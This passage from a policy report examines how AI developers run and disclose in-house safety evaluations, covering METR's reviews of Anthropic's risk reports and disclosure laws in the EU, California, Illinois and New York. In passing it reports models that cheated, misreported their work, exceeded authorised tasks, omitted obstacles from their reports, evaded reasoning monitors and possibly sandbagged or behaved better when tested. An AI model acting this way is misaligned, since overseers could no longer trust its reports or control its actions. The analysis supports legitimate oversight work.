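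A developer's evaluation team could meet the stricter conditions if it reported to someone outside the product side of the company and took no part in training the models. But this could weaken the tests, because good elicitation sometimes requires further training of the model, and the best people to do this are often those who trained it originally. As a compromise, the looser category would let an engineer help test any model she had not worked on.

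Under European law on pressure equipment, governments may let a company's own inspectorate approve boilers and pipework instead of an outside body, but the company may use that equipment only at its own sites. If the inspectors are too lenient, much of the damage falls on the company itself. An AI developer, however, sells access to its model to millions of people, so a lenient evaluation mostly endangers others.

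### Who does these jobs at an AI developer

| Role | Duty under GLP | Nearest equivalent at a developer |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsor | Starts and pays for the study | The company, through the managers planning the release |
| Study director | Runs the study and signs the report | The scientist in charge of tests for one danger |
| Quality assurance | Checks the study and compares the report with the raw data | An internal review team outside the evaluation group |
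| Management | Appoints the others and acts on problems | The executive who decides on the release |
| Archivist | Keeps the plan, data and report | Usually nobody with this as a separate duty |
| Outside inspector | Visits the laboratory and can reject its studies | No general equivalent |

Under GLP, quality assurance reports to management. That would be a serious weakness at an AI developer, where the executive who decides on the release may have the strongest reason to ignore bad news. The internal reviewers should therefore also report to the board, preferably to directors who don't run the company.

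Few developers document anything like this. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored twelve companies' policies on whether they gave a senior executive specific responsibility for risk. Anthropic scored 75%, and Microsoft, Cohere and the Emirati company G42 each scored 25% for mentioning a related role. The median was 0%. Seven of the twelve scored 0% on internal audit. These scores measure only what the companies wrote in their frameworks, so a company with a competent audit department would still score 0% on internal audit if its framework didn't mention it.

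OpenAI's framework separates advice from decisions. In the April 2025 version, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes recommendations, the chief executive or a delegate decides, and a committee of the board can overrule them. The advisory group is still a weaker check than a quality assurance unit that compares every report with the raw data.

Anthropic has come closest to an internal check of this kind. Its Alignment Stress-Testing team reviewed the company's 2025 pilot report on the danger of sabotage by its models. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* links to that review and to one by METR, and acknowledges that the report's main team did not endorse every concern in them. Publishing unresolved disagreements helps readers see where the evidence is weak. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints members of the company's board, can also request an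 outside review of the company's risk reports, but it had not done so for the August 2026 report (thezvi, 2026, *Anthropic Risk Report*).

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports

In 2026 METR reviewed two of Anthropic's risk assessments of Claude Opus 4.6. One was a report on sabotage, meaning actions the model takes on its own that contribute to a later catastrophe, such as planting weaknesses in code or corrupting the training data of future models. The other was a section of Anthropic's February risk report on whether the model could automate scientific research, especially research on AI itself. Anthropic concluded in both that the risk was very low.

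| | Sabotage report | Section on automated research |
|---|---|---|
| Unpublished evidence METR saw | The full text, a draft of the internal review, and answers to over two dozen questions | An internal review, some monitoring results, and details of a staff survey |
| METR's view of the conclusion | Agreed, with significant doubts about parts of the argument | Agreed, but mainly because of evidence from outside the report |
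| What Anthropic removed from METR's review | METR reworded one minor point | Nothing |
| Criticisms METR dropped after revisions | Two significant and six minor | One significant and one minor |

Anthropic had redacted five passages from the public sabotage report, and METR read them all. Anthropic said that four of the cuts protected intellectual property and one protected public safety. METR found that one of the four was commercially sensitive but contained no intellectual property. It thought all five cuts were reasonable, but that Anthropic could have released part of one passage with little downside. Readers who can't see the passages learn from METR's review that the redacted text would not have changed METR's main conclusions.

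METR's most serious objection to the sabotage report was that Opus 4.6 may have recognised artificial tests and behaved better in them. METR was also uncertain about Anthropic's claim that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide bad intentions from its evaluators. METR itself had found 19 cases of cheating by Opus 4.6 and five by its predecessor, although it had not looked for them in exactly the same way. Anthropic privately told METR that one of Anthropic's experiments had flaws that probably made Opus 4.6 look more capable of secret sabotage than it was. This slightly reassured METR about the model but made it slightly worried about Anthropic's other experiments.

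Anthropic based its conclusion about automated research mainly on a survey of 16 employees. It asked them whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. Three said this was likely and two thought it was already possible. Anthropic contacted these five to clarify their answers and then reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold.

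METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) identifies several problems with Anthropic's survey of five employees. The lowest probability they could choose was "under 50%", so an answer from someone who thought the chance was 40% would have counted as reassuring. The survey's title named the danger level Anthropic hoped to rule out. One employee never directly answered the question, and Anthropic counted this as a "no". METR saw summaries of the follow-up conversations and had no reason to think Anthropic had strongly pressured anyone.

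Requestioning only the five employees who gave alarming answers biased the survey, even if the questioning was polite. Some of the other 11 might also have changed their minds in the opposite direction if asked again. A quality assurance unit would probably have told Anthropic to requestion all 16 or none. To Anthropic's credit, it had published the five original answers in the model's system card.

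METR (2026) wrote in its summary that it would probably have rejected the conclusion about automated research based on Anthropic's original evidence alone. It accepted the conclusion because of its own tests and because, after months of public use, nobody had credibly reported that the model was automating an important field. But evidence from public use isn't available when a company decides whether to release a model, so an in-house report that needs such evidence to be convincing can't justify the release.

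METR published two versions of each review. For the sabotage report, it reviewed the text it received on 11 February and sent Anthropic comments. Anthropic revised the report, and METR then reviewed the 3 March version. METR (2026) recommends the earlier review because it assesses what Anthropic originally wrote. Readers who saw only the later review would have thought Anthropic's first attempt was better than it was. For the section on automated research, METR based the second version on changes it expected Anthropic to make.

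A nondisclosure agreement covered both reviews and allowed Anthropic to redact sensitive information or veto publication altogether. METR could say publicly that a review was under way, so if Anthropic had vetoed publication, people could at least have noticed that the review never appeared. METR wants future agreements to allow only redactions.

METR distinguishes such reviews from an independent assessment. In a review, the developer chooses the question, writes the argument and supplies most of the evidence, and METR judges whether the conclusion follows. After the 2025 pilot, METR acknowledged that its methods would not withstand a developer that tried to game them. It said outsiders should also make their own assessments, which might consider different dangers. METR's Frontier Risk Report was an assessment of this kind. A reviewer can also miss what the developer leaves out. METR did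 not examine whether Anthropic should have published the additional information it gave METR privately.

### Unsupported conclusions

METR's complaint about the section on automated research resembles a broader criticism from 2025 that developers' evaluation results mostly did not support their safety claims. For example, OpenAI's o3 matched or beat human experts on several biology tests. OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices with known biological threats, but didn't explain how it knew that o3 couldn't already do so. Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked dangerous abilities in this area, but didn't compare its scores with people's.

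The critics also suspected weak elicitation. Google DeepMind gave a model one attempt at each task in a test of AI research and reported a score of about 0.15. When it later allowed for several attempts, the score rose to about 0.72. Both figures may be correct, but the second is closer to what a persistent user could achieve.

Part of this criticism is out of date, because OpenAI no longer argues that its best models lack dangerous biological abilities. It places GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, in its "High" category for biology and chemistry and relies on safeguards. When a company relies on safeguards, readers need to know how well they work, and a low score on a biology test would matter much less than it did in 2025.

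*OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a post on LessWrong, argues that OpenAI had not convincingly shown that GPT-6 Astra was its "most aligned" model, meaning the one that most reliably acts as intended. OpenAI published its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 3 September. According to the card's change log, the company expanded its account of the tests' limitations six days later, adding that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability in all settings. Readers needed this caveat on the first day, but OpenAI dated and described the correction, much as Good Laboratory Practice (GLP) would require, which was better than changing the card silently.

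### Late and missing system cards

In some cases there was no card to criticise when the model came out. The companies' own announcements and documents from 2025 largely confirm these complaints:

| Model | Release | First system card or equivalent | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's deep research | 2 February | 25 February | About three weeks |
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March | 16 April | About three weeks |
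| OpenAI's GPT-4.1 | 14 April | None | – |
| xAI's Grok 4 | 9 July | 20 August | Six weeks |

Google called its first release of Gemini 2.5 Pro experimental, although the public could already use it. OpenAI said GPT-4.1 needed no card because it was not a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable. Exempting weaker models is sensible if a company does so consistently, since they are unlikely to add much danger. But the developer decides which models count as frontier models, and an outsider cannot check that decision without the test results that the card would have contained.

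xAI's card, when it finally came, did report tests for dangerous abilities. But a late card still deprives customers and outside experts of the information when they could most use it. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and its card on the same day in September 2026, so a developer can evidently have the document ready in time even for its most dangerous model.

### Meta's research on young users

The best-known accusations that a technology company withheld in-house findings concern Meta's social networks, but the documents behind them are more ambiguous than the headlines. In 2021 The Wall Street Journal published internal slides leaked by Frances Haugen, a former employee. According to one slide, Instagram made body image issues worse for one in three teenage girls. Meta, then called Facebook, replied that the figure applied only to girls who already had such issues. It added that for 11 of the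 12 problems surveyed, including loneliness and anxiety, more of the affected girls said Instagram had helped them than said it had harmed them.

The slides, which Meta later published with its own annotations, support the company on the first point, because the slide's headline did exaggerate the survey result. But Meta had written that headline itself, for its own staff, and it released the research only after the leak. The company had little reason to keep the survey secret if it was as reassuring as Meta claimed. A survey too weak to publish could hardly be used to reassure parents.

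Two former Meta researchers, Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage, told a US Senate hearing in September 2025 that the company had suppressed research on harm to children in virtual reality. They said its lawyers had interfered with studies and discouraged staff from collecting evidence of such harm. Meta called the allegations nonsense and said it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues in this area since 2022, some on young people's safety. But Meta could have approved that many studies and still made researchers avoid certain questions, as the two alleged. If the researchers are right, rules on publishing results would not have helped much, because the company would have had fewer results to publish.

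In November 2025 Reuters reported on court filings about a 2020 project in which some people stopped using Facebook for a week. According to the filings, they felt less depressed, anxious and lonely afterwards, and Meta ended the research. Meta said the study's method was flawed. That is plausible, because participants knew they had given up Facebook and may have expected to feel better. The project also did not focus on young users. Still, a company that stops a study because of a flaw can publish the result and describe the flaw.

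These accusations come from leakers, former employees and opponents in court, who all had reasons to choose the most damaging material. Outsiders can't correct for that because Meta holds the rest.

### The case for in-house evaluation

In-house evaluators have advantages that outsiders struggle to match. They can test a model repeatedly during training, when faults are easiest to fix, and can examine versions without safeguards. They know how the company built the model and can ask the engineers about an odd result the same day. OpenAI's staff could start testing Astra months before SecureBio got its four days with the model. Moving all evaluation to outside bodies would probably lead to fewer tests and slower fixes.

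Companies also sometimes act on results when doing so costs them money. OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it in late September after internal tests. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, did not always accurately disclose what it had done, and tended to go beyond its authorised task without asking. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* adds that the model sometimes used outside tools when this could be unsafe, although it was better at finishing difficult work. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar".

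After in-house tests, OpenAI gave up a more capable product shortly before its annual developer conference, and as far as is known no regulator had told it to. This is strong evidence that in-house tests can stop a launch. It is weaker evidence that companies publish the results, because the news came out through The Wall Street Journal and the press accounts describe the model's faults without giving scores.

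OpenAI kept working on the underlying model and launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). OpenAI disclosed in the system card (quoted at length in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*) that the new model was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting its work. That sounds like a milder form of one of the faults for which OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1. OpenAI may have had good reasons to accept it in one model and not the other, but an outsider can't tell how bad the fault has to be before the company cancels a launch.

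Companies also publish other unwelcome results. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that models of this class could evade the monitors that read their reasoning, at least when testers instructed them to try. Anthropic raised two of its four risk ratings in August 2026, though neither went above "low". *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's commentary on the company's risk report, links one of the changes to an eleven-month gap in the software classifiers that Anthropic uses to screen for dangerous content. Anthropic had not noticed the gap earlier and disclosed it in the risk report.

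These examples disprove the crude claim that companies publish only good news about themselves, though they can't show how often companies withhold bad news.

### The biology case inside one company

Suppose the developer in the biology case had adopted the roles from GLP and the independence rules for in-house inspectors. It would put the test on the master schedule before anybody knew the result. One scientist would sign a report covering the runs with safeguards on and off. A reviewer from another part of the company would compare the report with the logs and send her findings to both the board and the executive in charge of the release. The logs would go into an archive that neither the scientist nor the executive could alter.

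The company could still release the model and publish nothing. But the executive could not later deny that the result existed, and the directors would have to decide whether they agreed with the decision. The company could also require its reviewer to sign a statement in each system card that the card fairly reflects all the biology tests on the schedule. She could not honestly sign it for this card, and readers used to seeing the statement would notice its absence. Whether this works would depend largely on whether she could refuse to sign without risking her job.

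A review like METR's would be less useful if the company showed the reviewer only a finished report. The report might cover only the test with the model's safeguards on, and the reviewer might approve its argument without learning about the other test. The reviewer should therefore start with the master schedule and choose which results to examine.

An in-house result can also be wrong, even if everyone is honest. OpenAI's own biology tests found little change between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, according to thezvi's account of the system card. Sequitur Research, an outside evaluator, found large improvements, while SecureBio found some improvements and some declines. thezvi suspects that the model recognised the tests and deliberately underperformed, which is possible but unproven. OpenAI published these conflicting results together. A company with only the in-house result would have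 seen no sign of a problem, so a second evaluator is useful even when the first result is not alarming.

OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is only a limited reason to trust the invented company in the biology case. A model that misreports its work and exceeds its instructions annoys paying customers, so OpenAI had a commercial reason to hold it back. A model that could help a novice make a biological weapon might be an excellent product for everyone else, and most of its potential victims would not be customers. Anthropic's disclosure of the gap in its classifiers is a closer precedent because the gap also concerned chemical and biological misuse. But Anthropic disclosed it voluntarily, and the invented company could withhold its result unless a law required it to report the result or submit to an audit.

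## Legal duties to disclose evaluation results

Statutes can bind developers that have not endorsed an integrity code or signed an agreement with an evaluator. The European Union and three American states have laws that deal with safety evaluations of the most capable AI models, though two of the state laws do not take effect until January 2027.

Disclosure laws can impose different duties. A duty to *describe assessments* requires a developer to explain how it tests for danger, which it can do without revealing any scores. A duty to *publish results* requires it to tell the public what the tests found, usually at launch. A duty to *report a dangerous finding* requires it to alert an authority as soon as it has one, regardless of its plans for the model. Lawmakers have often required descriptions of AI testing and sometimes required results, but they have very rarely required prompt reports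 of dangerous findings.

### Duties in force in the EU and California

The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and since August 2026 the European Commission has had the power to fine developers who break them. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations is presumed to have. Developers must evaluate these models, including by trying to make them misbehave, and must assess and reduce the risks. They must also keep technical documents that include their evaluation results and provide them on request to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The Act does not require developers to publish the results.

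A voluntary Code of Practice explains how a developer can comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it in 2025, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Under that chapter, a developer must give the AI Office a Model Report by the time it puts a model on the EU market, or up to 15 business days later if it has acted in good faith and supplied an interim report. The Model Report covers the evaluation results, the developer's reasons for considering the remaining risk acceptable, and the evaluators' access and resources. It also includes at least five samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. These are chosen at random, which stops the developer from picking the most reassuring answers.

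The Code also requires that "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" test the models, as quoted by Charnock and colleagues. A developer can skip this step if the model is at least as safe as one already assessed, or if the developer searched properly and found no suitable evaluator. The developer should attach the evaluators' reports to its own and leave the evaluators in control of publishing their findings, but only as far as existing confidentiality agreements allow. A restrictive contract can therefore still prevent an evaluator's report from being attached.

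The public is entitled to much less information than the AI Office is. A signatory must publish a summary of its Model Report only if and insofar as this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and it can leave out sensitive commercial information. The signatory initially decides what is necessary.

California requires more disclosure to the public and less to its own officials. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, mainly affects "large frontier developers", companies that train a model with more than 10^26 operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. By the time such a company deploys a new model, it must publish a transparency report summarising its assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how much outside evaluators were involved. A system card can serve as this report.

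If the law had applied in 2025, xAI would have violated it by waiting until six weeks after launch to publish the Grok 4 model card, assuming the model and the company were above the thresholds. Google could not have defended its late model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro by calling the release experimental, because under the law a developer deploys a model whenever it makes the model available for others to use.

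The law is less demanding about content. It requires summaries but sets no minimum level of detail, and it covers only assessments that the developer conducted under its own safety framework. A company could state that an outside non-profit tested the model for four days without mentioning that the company had a veto over the non-profit's report.

Two other provisions partly make up for this. The first bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those that were reasonable and made in good faith. It is the closest counterpart in AI law to the rule against falsification by omission. The second limits redactions to those necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The developer has to describe what kind of material it redacted and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted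 text for five years. Nobody outside the company has to approve redactions in advance.

A developer doesn't need a transparency report for a model it uses only internally. Instead, a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it sets. These summaries are exempt from the state's public-records law.

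| In force in December 2026 | EU AI Act | EU Code of Practice | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must disclose | Developers of models with systemic risk | Those that signed | Mainly large frontier developers |
| What | Documents with evaluation results; serious incidents | Model Report; public summary where necessary; serious incidents | Summaries of assessments, results and outside involvement; critical safety incidents |
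| To whom | AI Office | AI Office; the public for the summary | The public; the emergency office for internal use and incidents |
| When | On request; incidents without undue delay | Around launch; incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | By launch; internal use about quarterly; incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger |
| What may be withheld | Officials must keep trade secrets confidential | From the AI Office, only what national security law requires; from the public, commercial and security details | Trade secrets and security matters, with an explanation |
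| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | None of its own; the Act's fines apply | $1 million per violation |

The penalties differ greatly. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) gives Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 as $33.24 billion. Three per cent of that is about $1 billion, while the Californian maximum is $1 million, which the company took in every 12 minutes. A large developer might still obey the Californian law to avoid a public lawsuit by the state's Attorney General, the only official who can seek the penalty.

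### Duties that start in 2027 or later

New York and Illinois have largely copied California's law. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as sharing a core template, including their definitions and thresholds. New York's RAISE Act, which the state amended in 2026 to bring it closer to California's, shortens the deadline for reporting incidents to 72 hours.

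Illinois went further in July 2026, when its governor signed SB 315 and it became the first state to require annual independent audits of large AI developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The engrossed bill, the version that one chamber sent to the other, requires each large developer to hire an auditor with technical expertise in AI model safety from 2028 (Illinois General Assembly, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*). Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the findings. The auditor can see the full text of everything the developer published in redacted form, but the developer may require the auditor to read it on site and may restrict note-taking.

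The auditor then reports whether the developer substantially complied with the law, how it deviated, and how well its internal controls work. The report must also name the people who took part, disclose their conflicts of interest, and explain the method. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report. The state also receives the redacted copy, so the auditor may be the only outsider who sees the whole report.

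The audit checks whether the developer followed its framework and does not retest the model. If a developer commits in its framework to a biology test without safeguards, then runs the test but leaves it out of its transparency report, a competent auditor should notice the omission. If the developer never committed to such a test, the auditor may have no deviation to report, however dangerous the model is.

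Lawyers differ on when Illinois will require transparency reports. The engrossed text starts the framework and audit requirements in 2028 but sets no separate date for the reports. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* puts the reports in 2028 too. The difference probably matters little for evaluation results, because the summaries in the reports cover assessments made under a framework that Illinois won't require until 2028.

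California's two newer laws regulate evaluators. According to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, SB 813 lets organisations earn a state designation by demonstrating their expertise, independence and documented methods, and AB 1405 requires AI auditors to register with the state. Neither law requires developers to have their models evaluated. The laws could help a customer or another state's regulator find a credible evaluator, but they will not by themselves make unpublished results public.

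| Not yet in force | New York's RAISE Act | Illinois's SB 315 | California's SB 813 and AB 1405 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audits in 2028 | 2028 for designation; 2029 for registration |
| Who has the duty | Large frontier developers | Large frontier developers | Verification organisations and AI auditors |
| What | Much as in California | Much as in California, plus the audit report | Evidence of their own competence and independence; registration |
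| To whom | The public and state officials | The public, the state emergency agency and the Attorney General | State officials |
| When | By launch; incidents within 72 hours | By launch; audit report within 30 days; incidents within 72 hours | By the dates above |
| What may be withheld | Much as in California | The same matters as in California, in the audit report too | No evaluation results are involved |
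| Maximum penalty | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | The same | None for a developer that has no evaluation |

### Alarming results and section 8(e)

An incident triggers the urgent duties in these laws. In California and Illinois, a critical safety incident includes harm from a catastrophic risk, and loss of control or theft of a model if either causes death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls also counts, even if nobody is hurt, when the deception shows materially greater catastrophic risk. The definition excludes deception in "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior".

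The exclusion is reasonable, since without it the companies that tested most thoroughly for deception would have to file the most reports. But it also shows how little the laws cover test results. A finding that a model gives novices substantial help with a biological weapon, for example, does not count as an incident, because it involves no deception and no injury.

Section 8(e) of the US Toxic Substances Control Act requires anyone who makes, processes or distributes a chemical to tell the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) immediately if they obtain information that "reasonably supports the conclusion" that it presents a substantial risk to health or the environment. They are exempt if they know that the EPA already has the information. The EPA generally allows 30 days. The duty covers information whatever its source, including in-house studies, and companies may not wait for conclusive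 proof. The EPA makes the notices public after removing confidential business information.

The best-known case concerns PFOA, a chemical that DuPont used to make Teflon. In 1981 DuPont found PFOA in the blood of pregnant workers at its plant near Parkersburg, West Virginia, and evidence that at least one had passed it to her unborn child. Later in the 1980s it found the chemical in public water supplies near the plant. By 1991 it knew that the level in some water exceeded its own guideline for the community. The EPA learned of much of this only after Robert Bilott, a lawyer suing DuPont, sent the agency documents from the lawsuit in 2001.

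The EPA brought a case against DuPont in 2004. DuPont denied that the law had required it to report the findings, and settled in December 2005 without admitting liability. It paid a $10.25 million penalty and committed $6.25 million to environmental projects. The EPA called this the largest civil administrative penalty it had ever obtained under an environmental statute, but DuPont's sales that year were more than $25 billion.

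DuPont withheld the blood results from the EPA for about 20 years despite a clear statutory duty to report them, and a private lawsuit did more to expose them than inspections did. But the EPA needed to show only that DuPont had the information and did not report it, not that PFOA had injured anyone.

Other companies besides DuPont also held back reports. In 1991 the EPA offered companies reduced and capped penalties if they searched their files and handed over what they should already have reported. Companies submitted more than 10,000 studies and reports. An AI version of section 8(e) might also need an amnesty at the start, because developers may be holding old results they would otherwise be afraid to reveal.

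A legal duty to disclose would also need a clear trigger. A vague standard would either produce more reports than officials could handle or let companies argue, as DuPont did, that the evidence was not strong enough to report. The simplest trigger would be a result that crosses a danger threshold in the developer's own safety framework. A company might respond by raising its thresholds or testing less, so the law would have to specify some tests and thresholds itself. It could also let the developer report confidentially at first, which would address most objections about helping attackers or revealing trade secrets.

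### Federal promises and confidential tests

The US government has no comparable powers over AI evaluation results and has relied mostly on voluntary arrangements. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order asking developers to give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. Officials finished a framework for testing these models by the beginning of August but kept it confidential. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* noted in September that neither the government nor the companies have to publish the results or say whether a company took part. OpenAI's Sam Altman said his company had submitted Astra and found the process "productive", but his comment does not show how Astra performed.

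Like any evaluator, the government has good reason to keep its test questions secret, but it has no good reason to hide which models it has tested. The government's testing centre, CAISSI, has also become less open. América TeVé's *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*, an Associated Press report from November, says that Congress began asking in August why the centre had suddenly stopped publishing its safety reports. Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISSI staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office, and critics fear that the White House could alter or suppress findings.

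The administration had also asked developers not to give Britain's AI Security Institute new models before release. It dropped this request in October, according to a Telegraph story that Reuters relayed (The Business Times' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*). The British institute can therefore again obtain results that the US government does not control.

Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September, which covers how they supervise themselves. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) lists the accord's four commitments: controls that monitor models for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological threats, an internal team to check that the controls work, an independent external auditor, and an independent board committee to which the team and the auditor report. The one-page accord is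 voluntary and says only that it may make sense "over time" to turn these steps into law.

After a meeting in December, the White House said that the companies had agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. They will also "aim" to have the board committee meet by the end of January, according to The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. None of the announced milestones involves publishing an evaluation or an auditor's report. A board that receives an honest audit might stop a dangerous release, but outsiders would have to trust that the board was diligent.

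The government has been firmer about incidents. Anthropic disclosed that models it was testing had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a State Department website between May and August. In October the administration's new Super Intelligence Force told developers to report and fix such incidents, and called this a national security duty rather than a voluntary step. UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*, citing Anadolu Agency and Axios, adds that the announcement specified no penalty and no way to check compliance. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) reports that Jay Clayton, the head of the force, said later that month that it was considering mandatory reporting rules. The force's recommendations are due around the beginning of February 2027.

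The demand is broader than the state laws because it covers the visa applications, which injured nobody and probably would not count as a critical safety incident in California. But it concerns what models do to other people's systems rather than what developers learn from tests. Congress could change this with the FRONTIER AI Act, introduced in July 2026, under which licensed organisations would assess large developers every six months.

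### Protection for people who disclose

Axios's November 2026 report on hidden reasoning in unreleased models also cited sources who claimed that models at Anthropic and OpenAI were becoming too hard to control. Some staff reportedly feared that executives would put profit before safety. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* adds that insiders debated whether to keep future models for internal use only. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI*, an OpenAI spokesperson told Axios that new safety requirements could slow releases, and an Anthropic spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". The sources' claims are unverified, and readers can't tell how many of the sources had seen the test results.

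If the sources were employees, California's AI law, SB 53, would not have protected them for talking to Axios. It protects "covered employees", those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, when they report a concern to the state Attorney General, a federal authority, or certain people inside the company. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public through a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has broken the law. An alarming biology result that the company left out of its transparency report could meet either condition.

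The law gives strong protection to the people it covers. A developer may not use a contract to prevent a protected disclosure. If an employee shows that her disclosure contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel, give monthly updates to the person who made the report, and share reports with directors every quarter, except with any director accused in the report. An engineer with no responsibility for safety has to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of legal violations but not every report of danger.

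Outside evaluators are in a weaker position than a developer's own staff. SB 53 defines a covered employee as "an employee" with certain responsibilities but does not specify the employer. A METR researcher could argue that she is covered and that a developer's nondisclosure agreement cannot silence her. But the section also tells developers to post notices for covered employees in their own workplaces, which suggests that the legislature meant the developer's staff. The engrossed Illinois bill has the same ambiguous definition. New York's general whistleblower law expressly covers individual independent contractors, but its coverage of employees of an organisation that works for a developer is less clear.

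The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act gives individuals, including contractors and consultants, immunity from trade-secret liability if they disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of law. An evaluator could use this route to report a system card they believe is unlawfully misleading, but not to report a danger that the developer is legally free to withhold.

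European protection is much broader. Since August 2026, the EU's whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act. It protects contractors, suppliers' staff and former workers as well as employees, so it would probably cover an outside evaluator's team. It can also protect someone who goes to the press, for example if the authorities did not act on a report in time or if the public is in imminent danger. But the person must be reporting a breach, and withholding a result from the public often isn't a breach.

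None of these laws protects an evaluation organisation from losing its access to the next model. An evaluator's contract can reduce the legal risk by exempting disclosures to a competent authority about serious danger from confidentiality, whether or not anyone has broken the law.

### Developers with public shareholders

Securities law became relevant to more developers in 2026. Meta and Google's owner, Alphabet, had been publicly traded for years. SpaceX, which now includes xAI, went public in June, and Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November. WLRN's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) calls Anthropic's initial public offering the biggest in history.

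American law requires listed companies to file annual and quarterly reports, which must discuss the main risks and known uncertainties likely to affect their finances, and to give prompt notice of certain events, such as a material cyberattack. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. Companies do not have to disclose every material fact as soon as it arises, and an alarming safety evaluation is not on the list of events that require prompt notice. The Supreme Court confirmed in *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024) that pure silence does not violate the main anti-fraud rule, but that a half-truth can.

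A developer that warns investors only in general terms risks telling a half-truth. Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed* notes that Anthropic listed "existential risks to humanity" among the risk factors in its prospectus. Such a warning may protect the company if something goes wrong later, but it could mislead investors if it describes something the company has already found as only a possibility.

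In 2018 Google discovered a flaw in its social network, Google+, that had exposed users' private data. Staff warned in an internal memo that disclosing it would attract regulators. Google's parent company, Alphabet, then told investors in its quarterly reports that its risk factors had not materially changed. Shareholders sued after The Wall Street Journal revealed the flaw. A federal appeals court ruled in 2021 that they could proceed, because warning investors that something might happen can mislead them if it already has happened. Alphabet settled in 2024 for $350 million without admitting wrongdoing. By comparison, the maximum penalty for one violation of SB 53 is $1 million.

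This precedent should worry a developer with an unpublished alarming result, but it protects investors rather than the public. If a model could help a terrorist but its safeguards seem adequate and sales are strong, the company may reasonably conclude that the result is not financially material. Shareholders also have little direct power at Anthropic, where the seven founders together hold 50.1% of the votes and the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of the seven directors, according to The Tech Portal.

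Listing has two other consequences for evaluators. Anthropic's non-founder employees could sell up to 10% of their holdings from the first day of trading. Anyone who sold shares because they knew of a material unpublished result would risk prosecution for insider trading, so the company needs to track who has seen such results. Evaluators also gain a route for disclosure, because the Securities and Exchange Commission forbids anyone to use a confidentiality agreement to stop an individual from telling it about a possible securities violation. The rule also covers people who aren't employees, so a member of an outside evaluation team could report that a developer had misled investors about a test.

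### The biology case under these laws

Suppose the company in the biology case is a large developer that has signed the EU Code and releases its model in California and the EU in December 2026. Under its own framework, it tested the model without safeguards, got the alarming result, and wants to publish nothing about it.

The company would have to report the result to the AI Office in the Model Report at or soon after the launch. European officials could then question the company's judgement about its safeguards, demand more information and ultimately restrict the model, but they would not have to tell the public.

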